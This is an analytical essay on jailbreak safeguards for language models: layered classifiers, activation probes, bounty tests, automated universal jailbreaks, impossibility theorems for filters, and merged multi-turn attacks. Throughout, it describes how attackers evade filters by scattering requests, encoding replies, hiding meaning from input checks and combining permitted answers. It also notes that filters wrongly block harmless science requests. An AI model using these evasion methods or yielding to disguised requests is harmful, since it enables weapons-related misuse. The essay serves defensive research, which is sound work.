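Defenders of the layered approach could reply that such disguises damage the answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Under two attacks that combined scattering with disguised replies, it got 32.3% and 49%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half.

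Answers of that quality would often mislead a novice, which helps the defender. But the gap between 32.3% and 49% worried Cunningham and colleagues, who took it as a sign that attackers could find disguises that degrade the answers less.

Later work at Anthropic supports the worry. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five science tests, mostly in biology, and compared the models' scores with their scores without jailbreaks. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to think, lost 7.7%.

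The main reason seems to be that stronger models are better at reading disguised text. Opus 4.5 could decode several formats that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded a question tended to answer it correctly. The same trend made newer models vulnerable to encoded requests in 2023. Here it removes the loss of accuracy that attackers used to face when they disguised a request. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on that loss when they argue that a model is safe to release.

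Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks. Performance fell more on questions that needed long reasoning than on questions of fact, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced it by 40% on average in a preliminary trial on a task that required the model to act over many steps. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average measures how much performance an attacker would keep after getting through, not how likely the attacker is to get through.

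### The exchange classifier

Cunningham and colleagues began the January 2026 redesign by replacing both filters with an exchange classifier. The classifier first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. Then, as the chatbot writes its reply, it checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far.

This helps with scattered requests because the chatbot usually has to reassemble the pieces before it can answer, and the reassembled text is easier to recognise. It helps with disguised replies because the prompt contains the key to decoding them. The change needed no special training, as the researchers simply gave whole exchanges to a classifier they had trained on prompts. However, running a larger model over every reply made the safeguards 50% more expensive.

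Anthropic rebuilt the older design and paid people to attack both systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, meaning answers that scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 drew answers to all eight questions, and testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier drew answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

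### The two-stage cascade

The next step was to reduce the computation that filtering requires. Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so a small classifier can screen everything and pass only the suspicious exchanges to a better one. The small classifier can flag exchanges readily, because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

The first-stage model was about a third of the size and cost of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, screening everything with the first stage costs about 0.33 units and the second-stage checks add 0.1, for a total of 0.43. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total. The cascade and newer, better-optimised classifiers together cut the cost by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, and the newer classifiers contributed more of the saving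 than the cascade did.

In a cascade, an attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the better one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. In new tests, people found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate, and needed 33 hours on average to find one.

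### The probe

Since the first stage dominated the cost, the final step was to replace it with something almost free. Like OpenAI's activation classifiers, a linear probe works from the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. The probe is a small formula that estimates from them whether the exchange is harmful:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t from every layer of the model. Training sets the constant b and the list w, which holds a weight for each activation. The score z_t is the sum of the weighted activations plus b, and it can be any number. The second line converts the score into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 4 becomes 98% and −4 becomes 2%.

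A probe adds little computation because it reuses work the chatbot has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A raw probe is too nervous to use. It makes a fresh estimate at every token, and a single high one could end a harmless reply. The researchers therefore train it on the average of the last 16 scores:

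average_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose that fifteen tokens in a chemistry lesson score −4 and one technical term scores 8. On its own, the term would give a probability of 99.97%. The average score is −3.25, which gives about 4%, so the lesson continues. If the text became harmful and every new token scored 4, the average would pass 0 at the ninth token, so smoothing delays detection by a few words. The live system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

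Training also needed adjusting because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with a harmless paragraph. If the same paragraph also opens a harmless exchange, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% for harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error by e raised to the power of its averaged score, so a token with an average of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. The probe can then give the opening a low score with little penalty, while a confident false alarm carries a heavy one. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it most.

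With both in place, the probe let through about 1.4% of these attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also made different mistakes from the external classifier. Their scores agreed less than the scores of two external classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. This may be the paper's most valuable result for a layered defence, because a second layer adds little if it fails on the same prompts as the first.

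Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, since an attacker can manipulate what a model writes more easily than the internal states behind it. This is plausible but not settled. In the small model that Wang, Qin and colleagues trained, the internal representations of jailbreaks were mixed in with those of harmless prompts. A probe trained on many jailbreaks could find differences that a plot doesn't show, but this result suggests that access to internal states doesn't by itself guarantee that a probe will catch jailbreaks. The 7,000 exchanges don't test Anthropic's argument, because the people who wrote them were not trying to fool a probe.

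In the finished system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. An external exchange classifier then gives a second score, and the system combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives a mildly suspicious score of 1 and the classifier a reassuring −2, the combined score is −0.35, or about 41%. That is below a 50% threshold, so the exchange would go ahead. Anthropic estimates that the whole arrangement uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier and adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

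### How many harmless requests get blocked

In a service that handled ten million exchanges, the first generation would block 38,000 (0.38%) and the finished system would block 5,000 (0.05%). Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop.

The two rates are not strictly comparable. The 0.38% was an increase over the unguarded model, estimated from those 5,000 conversations, and it came from a different set of classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their rebuilt version of the old design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The finished system also blocks more than the two intermediate designs.

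| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Blocked per ten million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 100 | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 150 | 3,800 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 27.8 | 3,600 |
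| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 3.5 | 5,000 |

The strongest claim for the redesign is therefore that it needs less computation. This matters because a safeguard that adds 1% to the computation is much easier to apply to every conversation than one that adds a quarter.

Some requests were rightly blocked, so even 5,000 overstates the number of harmless ones. Mistaken blocks also fall mostly on a small group of people. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A rate of 0.05% across all users could be a serious nuisance to a working biologist. Such complaints can persuade a developer to loosen its filters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut that model's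 biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026.

### Whether the newer designs are really harder to break

The vulnerability rate fell from 18.7 per million queries to 8.8 and then to 5.1, but these rates are based on very few vulnerabilities, so they are weak evidence of steady progress. The intervals in the table, which treat vulnerabilities as rare, independent events (a Poisson distribution), overlap almost completely for the old design and the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would still get a result at least this good by chance about a quarter of the time.

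The evidence is a little stronger when the three newer designs are taken together. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against them, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in favour of the newer designs between 4% and 5% of the time. That is suggestive, but the real uncertainty is larger because queries are not independent. One skilled person can use the same idea to find several vulnerabilities, and thousands of careless attempts can lower the rate without the system being any stronger.

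Testers found no universal jailbreak against the finished system in 198,000 queries, but this is only weak evidence that it resists them better than the old design. They found four against the old design in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 on average, and none roughly a third of the time.

Other conditions changed between the tests. The old design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues think the classifier matters much more than the model it guards. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with the marking criteria. Those changes should have made successful attacks more likely, so if anything the comparison understates the newer systems' strength.

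Anthropic designed these tests, chose the questions and set the standard for success. There is no sign that it hid bad results, and the paper discloses an important one in a footnote. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, although the programme's own testers had found none. A bounty evidently measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and a more capable group can find jailbreaks that they miss.

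In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack raised average scores on a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some further prompting. Zhu and colleagues later ran it against Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy on the harmless tests.

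These results rule out the strongest version of the view, that a good enough filter can block all universal jailbreaks. They are weaker evidence against the claim that bypasses take a lot of time and skill. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people with less time. Most of the other jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried almost never got past the classifier, and those that often did usually reduced the model's accuracy more. However, using a universal jailbreak may not require the skill needed to find one. A novice could copy a finished prompt, which would keep working until the developer noticed and retrained the filter.

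### Checks across many conversations

The automated attack also needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, and anyone reviewing the account's logs would have a good chance of noticing them. UK AISI concludes that developers should look for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It says its own accounts were exempt from the bans that repeated flags would probably bring, so the test removed one of the layers on which the view depends.

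Anthropic has layers of this kind. It says its safeguards plan for more capable models backs up the real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards. These can be slower and use more compute, since no user is waiting for them. The plan also exempts some users from the real-time classifiers, which spares legitimate researchers from false positives but makes their accounts more valuable to a thief.

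A newer layer has the chatbot assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each reply, prompting Claude to report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

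That rate would be far too high for blocking. Ten million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false flags, twenty times the finished filter's total refusals. The rate may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely, and Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. However, the percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they can't show how much misuse both missed. A prompt that can manipulate the model's answer might also manipulate its assessment.

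## The view that no filter can catch everything

Some researchers think that some attacks will get through however many layers of filters a developer adds. Supporters of layering hope that each layer will catch most of what the others miss. The sceptics argue mathematically that, for certain kinds of forbidden content, nobody can build a filter that blocks all of it and nothing else. They also point to defences that looked nearly perfect in their designers' tests and then failed against attackers who adapted to them.

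### Rules that no program can check

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the mathematical argument in *LLM Censorship*. They divide a filter's rules into syntactic and semantic ones. Syntactic rules concern a text's form, such as whether it contains a banned word, and a program can check them by inspecting the text. Semantic rules concern what a text means or does, such as whether it would help someone commit a crime. Moderation models mostly enforce semantic rules.

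Chatbots write computer programs, so a filter must sometimes judge what a program would do if someone ran it. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem (1953) to this task. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, the theorem implies that no algorithm can always tell which are which, so some semantic rules are undecidable.

Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program would ever delete the user's files. For any program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q in a sealed simulation and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them only if Q finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist.

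Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a general limit on filters in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a filter sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. For a model that can produce every possible text, they prove that a policy has an exact filter if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is undecidable, a sound filter must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Using a language model as the filter doesn't help, because it is an algorithm too.

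It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Real chatbots have a maximum reply length, so they can produce only finitely many replies, and a developer could in principle label each one in a table. Amer and colleagues accept that an exact filter then exists. The table would be far too large to build, though, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible replies of just 100 tokens. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they point out that antivirus companies still struggle to work out what unfamiliar programs do.

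The "infinitely many" mistakes may also be on texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden output and has an arbitrarily low rate of blocking permitted ones. The filter allows a long list of common harmless outputs and blocks everything else. Their proof doesn't provide a practical way to compile the list, but it means that undecidability sets no minimum average error rate.

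An average over ordinary use can be misleading, however, because attackers look for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues express this with a simple bound:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least harm such an output does. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and 1% of those attacks succeed, ten million uses will produce about ten forbidden outputs. Measuring σ requires attacking the filter, because the filter's error rate on ordinary conversations gives no estimate of it.

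*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broader claim that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. To reach this conclusion, Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. NIST announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof.

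The step from the theorem to jailbreaks looks weak. Vassilev shows that a checker cannot verify a particular statement about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. Also, a filter that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak, so an impossibility result must account for the harmless prompts that the filter has to let through, as Amer and colleagues' theorem does. Vassilev's proof doesn't establish the conclusion, though it may well be true of any filter worth using.

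### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

The other main argument in *LLM Censorship* would hold even if a filter applied its rules perfectly. A user can ask for several permitted pieces of information in separate conversations and combine them into something the rules forbid. Suppose a company's chatbot must not reveal anyone's salary but may give payroll totals. It reports that a team of six costs £312,000 a year and, in another conversation, that five named members of the team cost £261,000. Each answer is allowed, but together they reveal that the sixth person earns £51,000.

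Glukhov and colleagues attribute the problem to the filter's limited information. It can check that each reply belongs to the permitted set, but it has no information about the other conversations or what the user will do with the pieces. They note that Isaac Asimov found the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots together poison someone by each performing a step that looks innocent. They argue that, in the extreme case, even a system that can give only two different replies can leak information through the choice between them.

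The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may output letters of the alphabet. Any forbidden document consists of letters, but only someone who already has the document knows how to arrange them. The argument therefore raises more concern about experts with a gap in their knowledge than about the novices whom Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop, although a chatbot might also help a novice with the overall plan.

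This weakness is also separate from single-prompt jailbreaks, since no individual message has to evade a safeguard, and a better filter on each message would not help. Reviewing logs across conversations might help if the user stays on one account and the provider keeps the records.

### Why a cheaper filter is at a disadvantage

A filter may also fail because it has too little time. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that use much less computation than the model they guard. They argue that this is the only case worth considering, because if a filter were as powerful as the model, the developer could use the filter in the model's place, and would then have to make the filter itself safe.

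The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle seals a message quickly but takes a chosen amount of computation to open. The steps to open it must happen one after another, so extra processors don't help. Cryptographers have proposed several such puzzles since 1996, but their security depends on unproven assumptions that certain calculations have no shortcut.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no prompt filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. A filter that blocked only 0.05% of the harmless prompts could therefore block only about 0.05% of the harmful ones. More training data would not help, because the filter would still lack the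 time the model has to work out what the harmful prompts mean.

The theorem proves that a model with this flaw exists, not that every model has it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, presenting the result as applying to any system that spends less computation on safety than on capability. It also quotes Gluch's view that nobody can make a model safe from the outside without understanding how it works inside.

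Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. There is some evidence of the same pattern with language-model filters. Fairoze and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, found that the gap in computing power between filter and model left commercial chatbots open to attack. In August 2026 the security firm Adversa AI, in *Grok chat history leak*, reported a prompt injection against the chatbot Grok whose content became readable only after it had passed the input check.

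The theorem applies to filters that run outside the model, whereas Anthropic's probe works inside it and can use what the chatbot has computed about a prompt. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the model itself, which is an argument for safeguards like the probe and for better safety training, but doesn't guarantee that either will work.

Another theorem concerns defences that rewrite dangerous prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a defence cannot do three things at once: make similar changes to similar prompts, leave safe prompts alone, and make every prompt safe. The computer-checked proof assumes that prompts form a continuous space with no gaps.

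Suppose prompts lie along a line according to how dangerous they are, and anything below 0.5 counts as safe. The defence must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe. A borderline prompt is not a serious danger, and Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions to show that clearly dangerous ones also get through. They say their result does not cover output filters or classifiers that reject prompts, so it has little bearing on most moderation models.

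### Published defences under adaptive attack

None of these theorems shows that people can find the holes in real defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that they can. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

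The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks with knowledge of each defence and ran them with a lot of computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not just fooled the automated scoring.

| Type of defence | Name | Tested mainly against | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
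|---|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
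| Separate filter | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | Model Armor | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The gap between the two kinds of test was very large. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues compare this with research on image classifiers, where defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks regularly failed against new ones. Their results are a good reason to give little weight to fixed tests, including SAVeR²'s perfect score on WildJailbreak and the automated test of Anthropic's first generation of classifiers.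 Anthropic's bounty programmes are better evidence, because testers could adapt after each failed attempt.

People were still better attackers than programs. More than 500 people took part in an online competition, and on a selected set of scenarios they collectively beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. A defence counted as beaten if any one participant succeeded, so the group's result doesn't show that a typical participant could beat a typical defence.

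The study is less informative about the strongest jailbreak filters. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested mainly against jailbreaks, and neither is a separate filter. Three of the four filters were small classifiers of an older design, and the automated attacker had access to their confidence scores, which a real service would normally hide. The success rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But the researchers reported that combining several filters failed to stop their attacks, which directly challenges the hope that layers will make up for one another's gaps.

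In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave filters more and more computation and found that harmful output fell at first and then levelled off above zero. This supports the view only slightly, because they identified harmful output largely by keywords, which is a crude measure, and because a plateau in one set of filters doesn't show that better filters would reach the same one.

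### What a bypass costs

One reply is that none of these results measure how much effort an attack takes. The theorems concern the worst case, and a weakness that exists somewhere among 10^470 replies may take longer to find than any attacker has. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show how to find a jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could withstand a well-equipped attacker, but did not study how hard it was to break.

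Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence isn't judged secure just because its attackers made little effort. Good ciphers meet that standard because breaking one would take more computation than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers no comparable security.

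It is fair to object to calling a defence secure if it can be broken with a day on a computing cluster, but needing that much computing is still a serious obstacle for many people. The automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers took months to develop, while some other defences can be beaten with a prompt that anyone can copy from a website. A test that records only whether an attack eventually succeeded would treat the two alike. Nasr and colleagues still call filters a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

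### Whether output checks escape the problem

Fairoze and colleagues conclude from their own attack that a prompt may hide its meaning from the input filter, but the chatbot still has to write an answer, which a filter can check. They think that input filters are worth keeping for efficiency, but that developers should put more effort into preventing harmful output.

Output checks can be very reliable when the forbidden content is a known list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check that let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The check compared each reply with a fixed set of secret values, so no prompt could change how it worked. This is a syntactic rule, for which an exact filter can exist. No list could cover all harmful advice, because people can express it in endless ways.

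Attackers can also ask for the answer in encoded form. Glukhov and colleagues argue that an encoded answer is just as harmful if the user can recover the original text. A filter that reads only the reply can't determine which encodings the user can reverse. If the user might be able to reverse any encoding, every innocent-looking reply could be a forbidden one, and a filter that applied this standard consistently would have to block everything or nothing. Unlike the argument from Rice's theorem, this one applies to replies of limited length. It doesn't contradict Amer and colleagues' result that an exact filter exists for such replies, because that result assumes a fixed set of forbidden texts, whereas here whether a reply is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode.

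The argument depends mainly on the assumption that a user might undo any disguise. In practice, the chatbot has to apply the disguise accurately, usually by following instructions in the prompt, which an exchange classifier can also read. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strictest result doesn't cover such filters. They maintain that some rules would still be undecidable and that users could still combine permitted answers into a forbidden one.

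Ball and colleagues prove a limit on filters that see both prompt and reply, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But the theorem assumes a malicious model and a kind of harm that no efficient filter can recognise in the text. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain customers. They say an output filter is trivial to build for content that is easy to recognise as harmful. Instructions for making a weapon probably fall in between, since an expert could often recognise them but a small classifier might not.

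### Security without perfection

Software companies have long worked under similar limits. No algorithm can identify every computer virus, but people still find antivirus programs useful. Engineers have also proved important properties of particular programs, including an operating-system kernel, even though no general method could do this for every program. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want developers to treat jailbreaks as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring, so that safety doesn't depend on a filter alone.

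The comparison with ordinary software has limits. According to NIST, Vassilev thinks that unknown software flaws have been hard to find and exploit, often requiring the resources of a state, whereas anyone can try a new wording on a chatbot. People can express the same intention in so many ways that a finite set of rules will leave more openings. Some software protections also don't transfer to language models. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions, such as a particular command to a device, if it sees every action and can stop each one. This could protect against a jailbroken AI agent carrying out harmful tasks. It can't help when the text itself is harmful, because the monitor must then judge what the text means before the user receives it.

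Amer and colleagues recommend that rule-makers stop requiring that a system never produce some kind of harmful content, and instead set a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and type of attacker. They also want developers to count the harm done by blocking, since a withheld answer may be the warning or remedy that someone needed. Under such a standard, one imperfect filter can rate much better than another. For example, one might let through a copied prompt on the first attempt, while another might hold out against a skilled team for months.

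Vassilev recommends continually searching for new jailbreaks, updating the guardrails in response, and limiting the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak require more resources than attackers have, which is more realistic than perfect resistance. But Vassilev warns that once someone finds a flaw in one company's system, others usually soon exploit it in systems that share the weakness, so defences have to be quick to repair as well as hard to break.

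## Does merging a conversation into one prompt make it more effective?

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025), published at the ACL conference as *M2S*, compares conversations with single prompts that merge the user's messages in one of three structured formats. The *M2S* abstract reports success rates of 70.6% to 95.9% for the merged prompts, a gain of up to 17.5 percentage points over the original conversations.

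Ha and colleagues point out that an advantage for merged prompts is counterintuitive, since a conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. But the figures in the abstract compare three attempts with merged prompts to one with the conversation. When each side gets one attempt, the results are much more mixed.

### Conversations that had already worked

The conversations came from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The team, mostly at the data and testing company Scale AI, had experienced red-teamers attack several hardened models, mainly versions of Llama 3 8B. In the main experiment, each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages. On the three defences that the team could test with both human and automated attacks, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher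 than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined.

That gap helped give conversations their reputation as the stronger kind of attack. But it doesn't isolate the effect of using several messages, because it also reflects differences between human and automated attackers. Li and colleagues warned against reading too much into it, and suggested either limiting human testers to a single message or condensing successful conversations into one prompt. Ha and colleagues did the second.

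The dataset contains 537 conversations with 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation. Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked against some system, so a success rate of 80% means that 80% of proven attacks also worked on a new model. An attacker starting from scratch would probably succeed less often. Li and colleagues also removed many of the conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity before releasing the data, so the results are weak evidence about the subjects that developers guard most heavily.

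Ha and colleagues ran each conversation and each merged prompt once on four models released in 2024, and a follow-up tried newer ones. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, using GPT-4o as the judge, and counted scores of at least 0.25 as successes. They chose that threshold because it best matched two safety experts' verdicts on replies to the original conversations. The same procedure on another dataset gave 0.26, which they took as confirmation. If scores move in steps of 0.125, as they do under StrongREJECT's original formula, the difference between 0.25 and 0.26 is larger than it looks, because a reply that scores exactly 0.25 counts as a success only under the first threshold.

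### One attempt each

| Model | Original conversation, one try | Three merged formats, one try each | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

The range in the abstract runs from the lowest to the highest figure in the last column, which lists best-of-three scores. The 17.5-point gain is the difference between GPT-4o's best-of-three score and its score for one try at the conversation.

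On single attempts, six of the twelve merged-prompt results were higher than the conversation's and six were lower. The average gain was 1.8 points, whereas the best-of-three scores were 11.0 points higher on average. Merging clearly helped on Mistral, where all three formats beat the conversation. On GPT-4o, two formats did better and one did slightly worse. On GPT-4o mini, the best format was ahead by a tenth of a point, and on Llama every format did worse than the conversation.

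Some of these differences could be due to chance, because with 537 conversations, two equally effective attacks could easily differ by four to six points in a single run. By that rough standard, five of the twelve results are clearly better than the conversation, two are clearly worse, and five are too close to tell.

The format that did best on GPT-4o did worst on Llama and Mistral. Ha and colleagues suspect that models differ in how they learned to process structured text, but say they can't test this without access to the models' training.

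The results look worse for merging under a stricter definition of success. Ha and colleagues also counted the replies that got full marks, meaning a score of 1.0:

| Model | Original conversation, one try | Three merged formats, one try each | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 33.0% to 44.7% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.0% | 10.1% to 11.2% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.6% | 12.1% to 13.8% | 24.4% |
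| GPT-4o mini | 31.7% | 15.6% to 22.9% | 36.3% |

On average, a conversation got full marks 25.2% of the time and a merged prompt 20.3%. Ten of the twelve single-format results are below the conversation's. The paper argues that merging makes harmful replies more severe as well as more common, but the increase in severity appears mainly in the best-of-three scores. Merging seems to have produced more answers of some use to an attacker but fewer of the most complete ones.

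### What three tries can do

An attacker who can recognise a good answer could try all three formats and keep the best reply. But they could also run the conversation three times, and Ha and colleagues ran it only once.

The Llama figures give some idea of how much the extra tries mattered. The three formats succeeded 63.1%, 62.6% and 59.2% of the time. If their successes were unrelated, the chance that all three would fail on a given request would be:

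(1 − 0.631) × (1 − 0.626) × (1 − 0.592) = 0.369 × 0.374 × 0.408 ≈ 0.056

At least one format would then succeed on 94.4% of requests. The observed figure was 70.6%, much closer to the 63.1% that would result if the two weaker formats added nothing. So the same requests tended to succeed or fail in every format. Whether Llama refused depended mostly on something the three formats had in common, such as the subject of the request or the wording of the messages.

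Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why extra tries often add less than such a calculation predicts. They analysed repeated attacks on several leading models, using 159 harmful prompts. If one request succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

This held for individual requests. But p varied widely between requests, and on most of the models, p was so close to zero for some requests that even many tries rarely worked. Putting the average p into the formula therefore gives an answer that is too high.

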